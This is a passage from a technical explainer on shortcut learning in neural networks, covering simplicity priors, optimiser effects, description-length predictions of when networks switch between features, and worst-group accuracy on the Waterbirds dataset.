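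The prediction assumes that P(S) is about the same for every training set of a given size. The two-rule example violates this assumption, since P(S) is about 2⁻¹⁰ for a sample without a counterexample and 2⁻⁴⁰ for a sample with one. When the choice between two rules depends on a few examples, the average over training sets can differ from the outcome for almost every individual training set.

### The preferred complexity depends on the architecture

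*Neural Redshift* tests a wider range of networks with random weights and concludes that a bias towards simplicity is not a general property of neural networks. ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight scale tested. In networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose steeply as depth or weight scale increased. Residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass its nonlinear step, kept complexity low, while multiplying internal signals together raised complexity. The number of units per layer made no difference.

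The researchers also built a network with no bias towards any frequency. It fitted its training data perfectly, but its output on other inputs looked random. A network therefore needs some bias to generalise, and it matters whether that bias suits the task.

One of their experiments applies this to shortcuts. Each image showed a handwritten digit beside a band of uniform brightness. The network had to output a number between 0 and 1 proportional to the digit. The band's brightness gave the same number except in 3% of the training images, where it was random. The researchers multiplied the signal by a constant just before each nonlinear step, which has a similar effect to changing the weight scale but doesn't disturb the optimiser. They then tested the trained networks with either the band or the digit randomised.

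Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units and a small constant had low complexity before training and relied heavily on the band after it. Accuracy on the digit was highest at an intermediate constant and fell beyond it, so too strong a preference for complexity can also keep a network from learning the intended rule. Shah and colleagues had found that changing the initial weight scale did not stop networks from using the simplest feature. This is expected for ReLU networks, because their preferred complexity barely depends on scale.

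The architecture's bias towards simple functions outlasted a complex starting point, at least in small ReLU networks. Researchers trained these networks first on rapidly varying data and then on slowly varying data. The rapid variation persisted at first but eventually vanished, so gradient descent did not simply stay close to the function it started from.

### How much the optimiser adds

If the prior alone determined which function a network learns, SGD would find each function about as often as a random search that stops at the first perfect fit. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared two variants of SGD with an approximation to such a search on the seven-bit task, and the probabilities agreed closely, with some scatter. They left out plain SGD because it never fitted the training data perfectly. A later comparison of several architectures on images and film reviews also found close agreement.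 In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) cite this agreement as evidence that SGD is not the main reason networks generalise. They add that kernel methods, which do not use SGD, generalise nearly as well. They argue that crediting SGD would require showing that other optimisation methods find functions that generalise significantly worse.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) made such a comparison in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. The volume hypothesis holds that weight settings that generalise well take up most of the space of settings that fit the training data. Earlier tests had conflicting results. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted up to 32 examples, and these networks did worse than ones trained by SGD. Yang and colleagues used much larger training sets and found that typical well-fitting networks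 often matched or beat trained ones.

Random search is impractical beyond a few dozen training examples, so Pakman and colleagues used a counting method from physics. To make it feasible, they restricted each weight to +1 or −1. The method flips a few weights at a time and tends to avoid combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The record of visits gives an estimate of how many weight settings have each combination. The table gives test accuracy for their smallest network, which had about 76,000 weights. Guessing would score 10%.

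| Images | Training examples | Typical perfect fit | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture's bias dominates as data accumulate. The accuracy gap between gradient descent and the typical perfect fit did shrink with more data in most cases, though for a deeper network on the digits it rose from 8.3 points at 300 examples to 12.6 at 600. A shrinking gap in points can also be misleading, because the two methods have less room to differ as accuracy rises. On the digits, gradient descent made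 58% as many errors as the typical perfect fit at 30 examples and 46% as many at 600, so its relative advantage grew. On the clothing images, its advantage shrank by both measures.

A typical network that fits all 600 training digits improves on guessing by about five-sixths as much as one trained by gradient descent, which suggests that the architecture accounts for much of the improvement. The results also come from small networks with two-valued weights, which may behave differently from ordinary ones. Still, they show that the choice of search method can matter a great deal when the training set is small, which is also when shortcuts are hardest to rule out.

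*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) provides more direct evidence on shortcuts by changing only the optimiser. It tests Muon, which Yunis also tried and which some developers of large language models have adopted for its speed. Muon rescales each update so that all the directions in the gradient matrix get changes of about the same size. In simplified networks without nonlinear steps, gradient descent learns patterns one after another, strongest first, while a simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed.

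Dragutinović and colleagues trained a convolutional network on images of handwritten digits, each with one bright pixel added at a position that identified the digit. Either the digit's shape or the pixel was enough to determine the label. On test images where the pixel belonged to a different digit, the network trained with SGD mostly classified by shape, while the one trained with Muon mostly classified by the pixel. Both networks had the same architecture and data, so P(f) cannot explain the difference.

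In another experiment, a linear network had seven input encoders and seven output decoders joined by a shared layer, and was trained on 14 of the 49 possible pairings. Both SGD and the simplified Muon fitted the training data perfectly. With SGD, the network learned the common rule and gave correct outputs for the other 35 pairings, but with the simplified Muon it memorised the 14 it was trained on.

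Such differences are arguably second-order when explaining why networks generalise at all, which is what Mingard and colleagues set out to do, and they accept that SGD may add useful biases of its own. But the differences matter for shortcuts, where the question is which of two rules a network learns when both do well in distribution. The Muon results don't make SGD a remedy for shortcut learning, however. SGD gave the better peak accuracy on images with the digit alone when the extra pixel was faint, but Muon did when the pixel was bright enough.

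### The objection to explanations by simplicity

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that accounts of neural networks use this principle without justifying it. Classical learning theory proves a link between simplicity and generalisation, but the simplicity is that of a whole class of functions. If the class is too limited to fit arbitrary labels, a function from it that scores well on enough training examples will probably score well on new ones. The newer accounts concern the simplicity of the one function that the network learned, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for that. They add that a function's description length depends on the language used, so a function with a short description in one language may have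 a long one in another.

The argument comparing probabilities of 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻⁴⁰ doesn't depend on the language used to describe functions, because it doesn't require a definition of simplicity. It needs only P(f), the probability that a randomly initialised network computes the function f, which researchers can estimate by sampling networks and counting how many compute f. P(f) depends instead on the choice of architecture and weight distribution, and *Neural Redshift* shows how much that choice matters.

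There is also a theorem about priors. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a result from what is known as PAC-Bayes theory. Suppose that training picks a function at random, in proportion to the prior, from those that fit m examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples, its expected error ε on new ones satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

If the target's prior is 2⁻⁴⁰, then P(S) is at least 2⁻⁴⁰, because the target always fits the training set. For δ = 0.05, the bound on the error is about 30% at 100 examples and 3.8% at 1,000. The bounds are looser on real images. With 10,000 training images and two classes, a convolutional network had an error of 2.3% on handwritten digits, against a bound of 13.4%. On CIFAR-10 its error was 32.0%, against a bound of 48.5%, which is barely below the 50% expected from guessing.

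Sterkenburg and colleagues anticipate this reply. Such bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data have a high prior probability, which depends on the task and isn't established by the theorem. This might be true because the world is simple or because people collect and label data in ways that create simple patterns, or it might be true only in particular fields. The seven-bit experiments best fit the last and weakest of these claims, since the simplicity bias helped with simple targets but was of little use with very complex ones.

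The theorem is also limited because it covers only in-distribution error, which can be low for a shortcut too. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a very simple solution to a problem that has resisted engineers for decades is probably a shortcut. It proposes training a small, limited network first. If that network does well on a task known to be hard, the dataset probably contains a shortcut.

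## Coloured digits: how the rule changes as the training set grows

The Bayesian calculation for untrained networks gave each rule a prior probability and eliminated any rule that mislabelled a training example. The calculation can also be written as a total in bits for each rule. A rule with a prior of 2⁻¹⁰ takes 10 bits to describe, and one with a prior of 2⁻⁴⁰ takes 40. In this version, a wrong answer on a training example adds bits to the rule's total instead of eliminating the rule. Marty and colleagues use such totals to predict the training-set size at which a network changes from one rule to another, and they tested the predictions on images of coloured digits.

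### The cost of a rule

Suppose Alice and Bob have the same N images, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can first send a rule that turns each image into probabilities for the labels, then send whatever Bob still needs to recover the labels exactly. If the rule gives the correct label a probability of p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p more bits for that label, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5. This is the cross-entropy loss in bits.

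On average, the total is

C(N) = L + N·c

where L is the number of bits that describe the rule and c is the number of bits per label that the rule leaves unexplained. Minimum description length (MDL) is the principle of choosing the rule with the smallest total.

The first term is fixed and the second grows with the training set, so a cheap but inaccurate rule can win at first and lose later. Let rule 1 be cheaper to describe and rule 2 more accurate. Their totals are equal when L₁ + N·c₁ = L₂ + N·c₂, which gives a crossover size of

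N* = (L₂ − L₁) / (c₁ − c₂)

Randomness in the labels that no rule could predict adds the same amount to c₁ and c₂, so it cancels out.

In a worked example, there are four ways to send labels that each have two equally likely values. Listing them outright takes 1 bit per label. A shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.30 bits per label to send. The intended rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and leaves 0.05 bits per label. The last rule also reads marks that identify where each image came from, like the metal token that identified a hospital on its X-rays. It takes 20,000 bits to describe and leaves no bits to send.

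| Training examples | Listing labels | Shortcut | Intended rule | Rule that reads marks | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 130 | 1,005 | 20,000 | Listing |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,050 | 20,000 | Shortcut |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,100 | 1,500 | 20,000 | Intended rule |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 300,100 | 51,000 | 20,000 | Marks |

The shortcut overtakes listing at 100/0.70, or about 143 examples. The intended rule overtakes the shortcut at 900/0.25 = 3,600 examples, and the rule that reads marks overtakes the intended rule at 19,000/0.05 = 380,000. Marty and colleagues therefore describe simplicity bias as a preference that depends on the amount of data, while others treat it as a fixed property of the learner.

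Listing labels corresponds to memorisation. It has no description cost because there is no rule to describe, but every new image costs a full bit. Memorisation and shortcuts are therefore both small-data solutions: they cost little to begin with and a lot per example. With fewer than 143 examples, even the shortcut isn't worth describing. (Weight decay puts a different price on memorisation, which experiments on modular addition measure.)

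A network can also follow a shortcut and memorise the exceptions. If 5% of N labels are exceptions, there are about 2^(0.29N) ways to choose them, so Alice needs about 0.29N bits to identify them. She would need the same number if the shortcut gave its answer a probability of 95% every time. The two-part description length therefore already includes the bits needed to memorise the exceptions, which is about 5.7 bits per exception in this case.

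The share of counterexamples affects the crossover size through c₁. For the next table, we assume that the intended rule is always right and needs 900 more bits than the shortcut.

| Shortcut is right | Bits left per label | Crossover size | Counterexamples in a sample of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 | 1,920 | 192 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 3,140 | 157 |
| 99.5% | 0.045 | 19,800 | 99 |
| 100% | 0 | Never | 0 |

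The crossover size differs tenfold between the first and third rows, but the number of counterexamples only halves. Rarer exceptions each take more bits to identify, so fewer are needed before the shortcut takes more bits in total than the intended rule.

In the last row c₁ equals c₂, as in the paired images of digits and vehicles, and no amount of data produces a switch. There is also no switch if the shortcut is both simpler and more accurate. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced a task of this kind, Colored MNIST, in which a network has to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The experimenters flipped 25% of the labels at random, then coloured each digit red or green so that the colour disagreed with the final label in 10% or 20% of the training images, depending on the group. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy on the training groups and 17.1% on a test group with the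 colours mostly reversed. A network that saw the same digits in grey scored 73.0% on the test group. In the training data, colour leaves about 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label and shape leaves 0.81, so a larger training set would only increase colour's advantage.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) includes a variant in which shape fully determines the label, so the formula does give a crossover size there. Colour predicts the label in this variant only because the experimenters kept more of the images in which colour and label agreed.

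### Digits, colours and watermarks

Marty and colleagues needed a task that let them set the accuracy and difficulty of each feature separately. They started with 280,000 handwritten digits, again labelled each one by whether it was 0–4 or 5–9, and flipped an adjustable fraction of the labels.

Each image belongs to one of two environments. In the first, images with label 0 are green and those with label 1 are red, and in the second the colours are swapped. Colour alone predicts the label fairly well if most images come from the first environment, but does not help predict it if the environments are equally common.

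The watermark is a column of 32 black or white pixels at the right edge of the image. Each environment has its own bank of K random patterns, and every image carries one pattern from its environment's bank. The watermark alone gives no information about the label, but it identifies the environment, and the environment and colour together determine the label exactly. This rule gets even the flipped labels right, because the colour depends on the label after flipping. It stops working if test images come from a new environment.

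The two main experiments had the following settings. The bits per label follow from the percentages.

| | Colour experiment | Watermark experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Images from the second environment | 25% | 50% |
| Flipped labels | None | 15% |
| Watermarks | None | 50 patterns per environment |
| Left unexplained by colour alone | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |
| Left unexplained by digit shape | 0 bits | 0.61 bits |
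| Left unexplained by colour and watermark together | Not applicable | 0 bits |
| Predicted order as data grow | Colour, then shape | Shape, then colour with watermark |

### Estimating the description cost

No general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program for a rule, and writing out a network's weights greatly exaggerates its cost. Marty and colleagues use prequential coding instead, following Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. Alice and Bob start with identical untrained networks and agree on the training procedure, including the random seed. They then proceed in blocks:

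1. Alice sends the labels of the first block, coded with the untrained network's predictions.
2. Both train their networks on that block, so the networks remain identical.
3. Alice sends the next block, coded with the improved predictions.
4. They train again on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels.

At the end, Bob has both the labels and the trained network, although Alice never sent him any weights. Blier and Ollivier calculated that listing the 60,000 labels of a standard digit dataset takes 199,000 bits. Prequential coding with a convolutional network took 4,100 bits, whereas storing the uncompressed weights of a network for the same task took more than 8.6 million.

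The bits that Alice sent cover both the labels and the network. To isolate the network's share, Marty and colleagues subtract what the labels would have cost if Bob had had the trained network from the start:

L ≈ Σᵢ [loss on example i before training on it − loss on example i with the final network]

On a graph of loss against number of examples, the description length of the rule is the area between the learning curve and its final level. Suppose the first 200 labels take 1 bit each to encode, the next 800 take 0.5 and the next 9,000 take 0.10, and the loss then settles at 0.05. The description length is 200 × 0.95 + 800 × 0.45 + 9,000 × 0.05 = 1,000 bits, the same as for the intended rule in the worked example.

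A rule that a network learns from few examples has a small area and counts as simple. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) shows that random labels also give an area of about zero when the final loss is measured on new examples, because memorising those labels doesn't improve predictions for any other image.

Marty and colleagues measured a single feature by training networks on images in which they had randomly shuffled the other features, so that only the chosen one helped. They estimated c separately, from the same networks' loss on ordinary test images.

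They also included partly learned rules. In the example, a network that stops after 1,000 examples has a loss of 0.10 and a description length of 200 × 0.90 + 800 × 0.40 = 500 bits. This partly learned version of the intended rule overtakes the shortcut at 400/0.20 = 2,000 examples instead of 3,600, and the full version overtakes it at 500/0.05 = 10,000. For any training-set size, the predicted rule is the one with the lowest total of description length and loss over the training set, counting partly learned versions of every rule.

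The assumption that L is fixed also holds only approximately when a rule is partly learned. Blier and Ollivier cite a classical result that a model with d parameters takes about (d/2)·log₂ n bits to describe after n examples, because more data justify recording each parameter more precisely. For 100 parameters, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples would add about 330 bits. The result depends on assumptions that neural networks rarely meet, but it suggests why a more precise version of the same rule becomes worth the extra bits as data accumulate.

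### What the networks learned

Marty and colleagues then trained new networks on ordinary images at many training-set sizes, averaging ten runs for sets of up to 500 images and three for larger sets. Every network was small, with two hidden layers of 256 units. To find out which feature a network used, they ran the same kind of randomisation test as Shah and colleagues, shuffling one feature at a time among the test images. The observed switch is the training-set size at which shuffling the new feature begins to lower accuracy more than shuffling the old one.

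In the colour experiment, networks trained on few images relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on the digit's shape. The change came at the predicted training-set size. More data therefore removed this shortcut even though the share of counterexamples stayed at 25%.

In the watermark experiment, more data eventually did harm. Reliance on the digit's shape rose up to intermediate training-set sizes, then fell as the networks learned to combine colour with the watermark. This combined rule is more accurate in distribution, where shape can reach only 85%, but it depends on the environment having appeared in training.

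Marty and colleagues conclude that a network is robust only when the size of its training set is between two limits. Below the lower limit it uses a shortcut, and above the upper limit it uses a complicated rule tied to the training environments. In the worked example the limits are 3,600 and 380,000 examples. However, they measured the two limits in separate experiments, one without watermarks and the other without a useful colour shortcut. If a training set had both, there might be no intermediate range in which the network learns the intended rule. If the rule that reads watermarks took 1,100 bits instead of 20,000, it would overtake the shortcut at about 3,330 examples, and the intended rule would never take the fewest bits in total.

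They also varied the settings to see whether the switches moved as predicted:

- **Accuracy of colour.** A less reliable colour cue leaves more bits per label, so the switch to shape comes earlier. They varied the share of the second environment up to 20%. If the description costs stay the same, the simple formula puts the switch at a share of 2% about five times later than at 20%.
- **Accuracy of shape.** More flipped labels make shape less useful, so the switch from shape to watermarks comes earlier.
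- **Number of watermarks.** With up to 100 patterns per environment, a larger bank takes longer to learn, so the switch to watermarks comes later. One figure caption in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula and the main text both give a delay.

Across all these settings, the correlation between predicted and observed crossover sizes was 0.976. The plotted points also lie close to the line where the two sizes are equal, which the correlation alone does not show, since it would be just as high if every prediction were doubled.

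### How much is prediction and how much is assumption?

The description cost of each feature is measured from how the same kind of network learns it. The result is therefore partly built in, since a network trained on few examples can use a feature that it learns from few examples. This measure of simplicity is closer to the number of samples needed to learn a feature than to the length of a program that computes it. The two can differ enormously, as they do for parity.

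They probably differ for the watermark too. Bob has the images, so he can list the 100 patterns himself, and Alice needs to send only one bit per pattern to assign it to an environment. With a short instruction for combining environment and colour, the whole rule might take a few hundred bits. A program that recognises handwriting would almost certainly be longer. A learner that tabulated patterns would need about 520 random images on average to see all 100, by a standard formula that Donoway and colleagues also use. If networks learned the rule with the shortest program, they should have relied on watermarks over shape early on. They relied on shape instead, so "simple" in this experiment means simple for this network to learn.

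Marty and colleagues measured each cost with only one kind of feature available, so the costs don't account for competition between features. Several kinds were available when the switches happened, and gradient starvation, for example, could have delayed the change from colour to shape. The close match in training-set sizes makes a long delay unlikely, at least in a small network with a colour cue that is often wrong.

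A simpler forecast might have done nearly as well. At each training-set size, it would pick the feature whose own network has the lower loss on ordinary test images. In the worked example, the digit network's loss falls below the shortcut's 0.30 somewhere between 200 and 1,000 examples, while the description-cost forecast puts the switch at 2,000. Description cost lags because it is a running total that includes the high losses on early labels. Blier and Ollivier observed such a lag on CIFAR-10, where one network's predictions beat guessing after 1,000 examples but its running total did so only after 5,000. Both forecasts would usually move in the same direction as the features change, so a high correlation is weak evidence for one over the other. The reported comparison covers only description cost.

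The predicted switches also depend on the size of the costs. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same area under the learning curve as a rough estimate, and explains why it is not rigorous. The area is the difference between two upper bounds, which need not be an upper bound itself, and it does not guarantee a program that can rebuild the network in a reasonable time. The paper also compares the area with a stricter code that describes the network without describing any particular training set. The area was typically several times larger, although the two measures rose and fell together. If the stricter costs were a third as large for every rule, every predicted switch would come at a third of the training-set size. The correlation would still be 0.976, but the predicted and observed sizes would no longer match. The match is therefore evidence about learning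 curves more than about the shortest description of a rule.

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give theoretical support for a closely related estimate. They prove that, on average, the excess cost is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, under a condition that fails for networks that underfit or strongly memorise. In their tests on CIFAR-100, three badly underfitted networks had a negative excess cost, although a description length cannot be negative. The proof may therefore not cover rules partly learned from very small training sets, where memorisation is most likely.

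### Do networks find the shortest description?

Marty and colleagues model a trained network as an optimal compressor, a learner that always ends up with the rule that compresses the training data into the fewest bits. Ordinary training doesn't explicitly minimise bits, so this is a hypothesis about what gradient descent happens to do, and other experiments are evidence against its strong form.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started with small networks that already solved formal-language tasks, such as matching brackets, perfectly. They trained these networks further with a penalty on large weights, with no penalty, or with a penalty on each bit needed to describe the network. In one bracket task, the perfect network took 113 bits to describe. An evolutionary search that penalised squared weights replaced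 it with a 1,140-bit network that fitted the training strings better but had a test loss 10.7% above the optimum. When that search could change only the weights and not the connections, the test loss was 1.2% above the optimum. The search that penalised description length kept a 113-bit network. Gradient descent with the ordinary penalties also moved away from the perfect solutions in the three languages where it could be tested.

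Training may fail to find a short description even when the objective rewards one. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) designed a training objective for transformers that includes the length of the weights' description. On an algorithmic task, a solution they built by hand scored well on this objective and generalised well, but standard optimisers starting from random weights did not find it.

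These results are compatible with the coloured-digit experiments if the claim is narrower. Among the rules that gradient descent can readily find, a network tends to use the one with the lowest score at the current training-set size, where the score reflects how fast the network learns each rule. The scores then depend on the training procedure, as Donoway and colleagues stress for their own version of the measure. For example, replacing SGD with Muon could change the crossover size even if the data stayed the same, and predicting by how much would require measuring the scores again.

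A universal code would not remove this dependence in practice. Shaw and colleagues explain that the lengths such codes assign can differ by a constant that does not grow with the data. This constant hardly matters for very large datasets, but in the worked example, where the switch happens at 3,600 examples, changing the difference in code length by 500 bits would move the switch by 2,000 examples.

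### Gradual changes and mixed rules

The theory predicts that a network switches entirely from one feature to another at a certain training-set size, but the trained networks changed gradually. They differ because each candidate rule in the theory uses only its own features, whereas a network can combine features from several rules.

Near the point where a network switches from colour to shape, combining the two can take fewer bits in total than using either alone. In the colour experiment, colour is right 75% of the time. Suppose the network has partly learned to read shape and is right 85% of the time from shape alone. Colour leaves 0.81 bits per label to encode and shape leaves 0.61, but an ideal combination leaves only 0.51. If adding colour to the shape rule takes 100 bits, the reduction of 0.1 bits per label makes up for that after about 1,000 examples. As the network gets better at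 reading digits, colour helps less and the network relies on it less.

The calculation also needs features that experimenters can shuffle one at a time. This is easy when a program paints the digit and adds the watermark, but hard in a photograph of a cow on grass, where light, posture and background vary together. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that several partly predictive features may interact in real tasks and leave a network with no single dominant feature. They used a small network and small images because each point on a learning curve requires training a new network. It is therefore unknown how well the predictions hold for larger architectures or natural images.

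### Changing the limits

Since more data can push a network past the upper limit, Marty and colleagues suggest that restricting the training set can act as regularisation, but this would be hard to use. In the watermark experiment, in-distribution accuracy keeps improving as the network stops using the intended rule, so a designer who tested only in-distribution would choose the larger training set. Finding the upper limit takes out-of-distribution tests, and a designer who already knows about the watermark can crop it out instead of restricting the data.

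Changing the kind of data looks more promising. Adding hospitals to a collection of X-rays, for example, could widen the gap between the two limits. If the new hospitals have different rates of pneumonia, shortcuts based on the original hospitals become less accurate, which reduces the lower limit. Each new hospital also adds its own marks for the network to learn, which raises the upper limit, as a larger bank of watermarks did. Adding more scans from the same hospitals enlarges the training set but leaves both limits unchanged.

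Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large general collection, changes the description costs. Marty and colleagues propose that a pretrained network has already learned some of the structure the intended rule needs, so the remaining cost is smaller. If pretraining cut the intended rule's cost from 1,000 bits to 190 and left the shortcut's at 100, the network would switch from the shortcut to the intended rule at 360 examples instead of 3,600. The benefit depends on which costs fall. If pretraining also made the marks easier to read, cutting the cost of the rule that uses them from 20,000 bits to 2,000, the upper limit would drop from 380,000 examples to about 36,000.

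Donoway and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a pretrained model already has a few candidate rules, including the right one. When asked "What is 2 + 2?", it might reply "4" or "a simple addition problem", and a single example can show which kind of answer the user wants. With eight equally likely candidates, three well-chosen yes-or-no labels are enough to identify the right one. More labels may be needed if the examples are random, because an example on which all the remaining candidates agree does not narrow the choice. The fine-tuning experiments test whether real language models behave this way.

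## Bird photographs: how many counterexamples a network needs

In the paired images, no training example contradicted the shortcut. Many real collections contain a few that do, and the Waterbirds dataset imitates them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The background is either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The network has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. About 95% of the training birds of each kind appear on the matching background. *ExMap* (2024) lists the sizes of the four groups:

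| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The 240 birds on the wrong background are the counterexamples. They make up 5.0% of the 4,795 training images.

### Average and worst-group accuracy

A network that used only the background would have an average accuracy of 95.0% on images like these but get every counterexample wrong. Its worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest of its accuracies on the four groups, would be zero.

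The test set has equal numbers of each kind of bird on the two backgrounds, because otherwise it would contain too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on them. To compute average accuracy, the experimenters weight the accuracy on each combination of bird and background by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so a network that misclassified all of them would lose only 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy.

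Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50 that had been pretrained on another image collection. It labelled every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On new images its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

### Model size, weighting and discarding

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested whether larger models rely more on spurious correlations. For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed, pretrained network, formed between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its outputs, and trained only a final layer on those. They also trained small convolutional networks of varying width to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits, where only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men.

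They compared three ways of training. The first was ordinary training on all the images. The second, reweighting, divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training set, so all four groups count equally. One waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. The third, subsampling, discards images at random until every group is as small as the smallest, which leaves 224 images for Waterbirds.

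In the table, a model is "small" if it cannot fit every training image and "large" if it can. The figures are errors on the worst group.

| Training | Model | Waterbirds | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Any size | About 44% | Over 50% |
| Reweighted | Small | 26.6% | 25.6% |
| Reweighted | Large | 42.4% at best | Over 60% |
| Subsampled | Large | Comparable to the small reweighted model, or better | 15.1% |

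Reweighting helped small models but did little for large ones. Subsampling, which discarded more than 95% of the images, helped large models a great deal. But on the portraits, it raised the best average error from 4.6% with ordinary training to 11.1%.

### Why a large model memorises the exceptions

A small model lacks the capacity to memorise the exceptions. If they carry a large weight, it has to find a rule that gets them right, and the background rule gets them all wrong. A large model can reach zero training error either by using the background and memorising the birds on the wrong background, or by using the bird and memorising the images in which it misreads the bird. Sagawa and colleagues hypothesise that training favours whichever solution requires memorising fewer examples.

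Suppose a model's best rule for recognising the birds themselves gets 10% of the training images wrong. On the full Waterbirds set, the model would have to memorise about 480 exceptions to that rule but only 240 exceptions to the background rule, so it would favour the background rule. In the subsampled set of 224 images, the bird rule has about 22 exceptions and the background rule has 112, so the model would favour the bird rule. Reweighting the full set would leave the counts at about 480 and 240.

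The example weights also lose their effect as training goes on. A linear model drifts towards the largest-margin boundary, which depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights.

Simulations with 3,000 artificial examples support this explanation. The spurious feature matched the label in 90% of them and was much less noisy than the core feature. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of large models levelled off at around 55%. When the experimenters replaced the spurious feature with noise, or made the groups equal in size, large models did better than small ones.

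Sagawa and colleagues also prove a version for a linear model whose inputs include noise coordinates, like those in the data of Bayat and colleagues. The weights needed to memorise an example add a roughly fixed amount to the sum of squared weights. If the model uses the spurious feature, that sum is at most a constant plus an amount proportional to the number of exceptions, whereas if it uses the core feature, which is noisy, the sum is at least an amount proportional to the size of the whole training set. If exceptions make up no more than one example in 2,001, a large enough model misclassifies at least two-thirds of its worst group. Without the noise coordinates, a reweighted model can keep the worst-group error below a quarter.

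The theorem requires at least 100 exceptions, and therefore at least 200,100 examples, so a large training set does not prevent the failure it describes. But its exceptions are about a hundred times rarer than those in Waterbirds. It also assumes that the core feature is the noisier one. In photographs, the bird may predict the label precisely but be harder to learn, and Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not settle this case.

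### Is size the problem?

Later comparisons, and some of the original ones, suggest that model size matters less than whether training continues until the model fits every example. In the 2019 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues trained the same large ResNet50 with group DRO, an objective that concentrates on the group with the highest current loss. With a strong weight-decay penalty, the model reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6%, and adjusting for group size raised this to 90.5%. Simply upweighting the small groups gave 88.0% once the experimenters had tuned the penalty and the stopping time. In the 2020 experiments, large reweighted models also did better than small ones on Waterbirds under a strong penalty, although a small model was still best on the portraits.

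Strong weight decay does not help by itself. When it was combined with ordinary training, worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%. The network could no longer memorise the exceptions, and because they made up only 5% of the loss, training left many of them misclassified.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, report a higher baseline of 81.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, from training that balances the two classes but uses no information about backgrounds. The 2019 figure of 60.0% therefore depended on the training recipe as well as the data.

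### Which feature the network learns first

Fazla and Hashemi derive a condition under which the spurious feature is learned faster at the start of training:

βₛ(2a − 1) > β꜀

Here a is the share of training examples on which the spurious feature agrees with the label. The strengths βₛ and β꜀ measure how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another through the spurious feature and the core feature, respectively. Strength is a form of availability. In a linear model, a feature's strength is the square of its size.

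The factor 2a − 1 comes from counting examples. Before training, the network's output is zero on average, so every example moves the output towards its own label with equal strength. All the examples strengthen the link between the core feature and the label. A share a of them also strengthens the link between the spurious feature and the label, while the remaining 1 − a weakens it, which leaves a net effect of a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1.

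With strengths of 2 and 1 and a = 0.95, the left side is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. This is greater than 1, so the network learns the background first. In the units of the derivation, the background's contribution grows at a rate of 0.9 and the bird's at 0.5. The two add up to 1.4 on a matching image, but on an exception they conflict, and the output moves away from the right answer at a rate of 0.4. The loss on exceptions therefore rises above its starting value of 0.69 while the loss on the other images falls.

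The derivation assumes an extremely wide network with separate parts for the bird and the background, and covers only the start of training. But a ResNet50 trained on Waterbirds behaved similarly. When Fazla and Hashemi fed it only the background or only the bird from landbird images, its response to backgrounds settled much sooner than its response to birds.

The condition does not depend on N, the number of training images. If *a* stays the same, ten times as many images push in the same proportions. With strengths of 2 and 1, *a* has to fall below 0.75 for the bird to come first. If Waterbirds had these strengths, a designer would have to add about 1,280 exceptions or discard all but about 720 of the 4,555 matching images.

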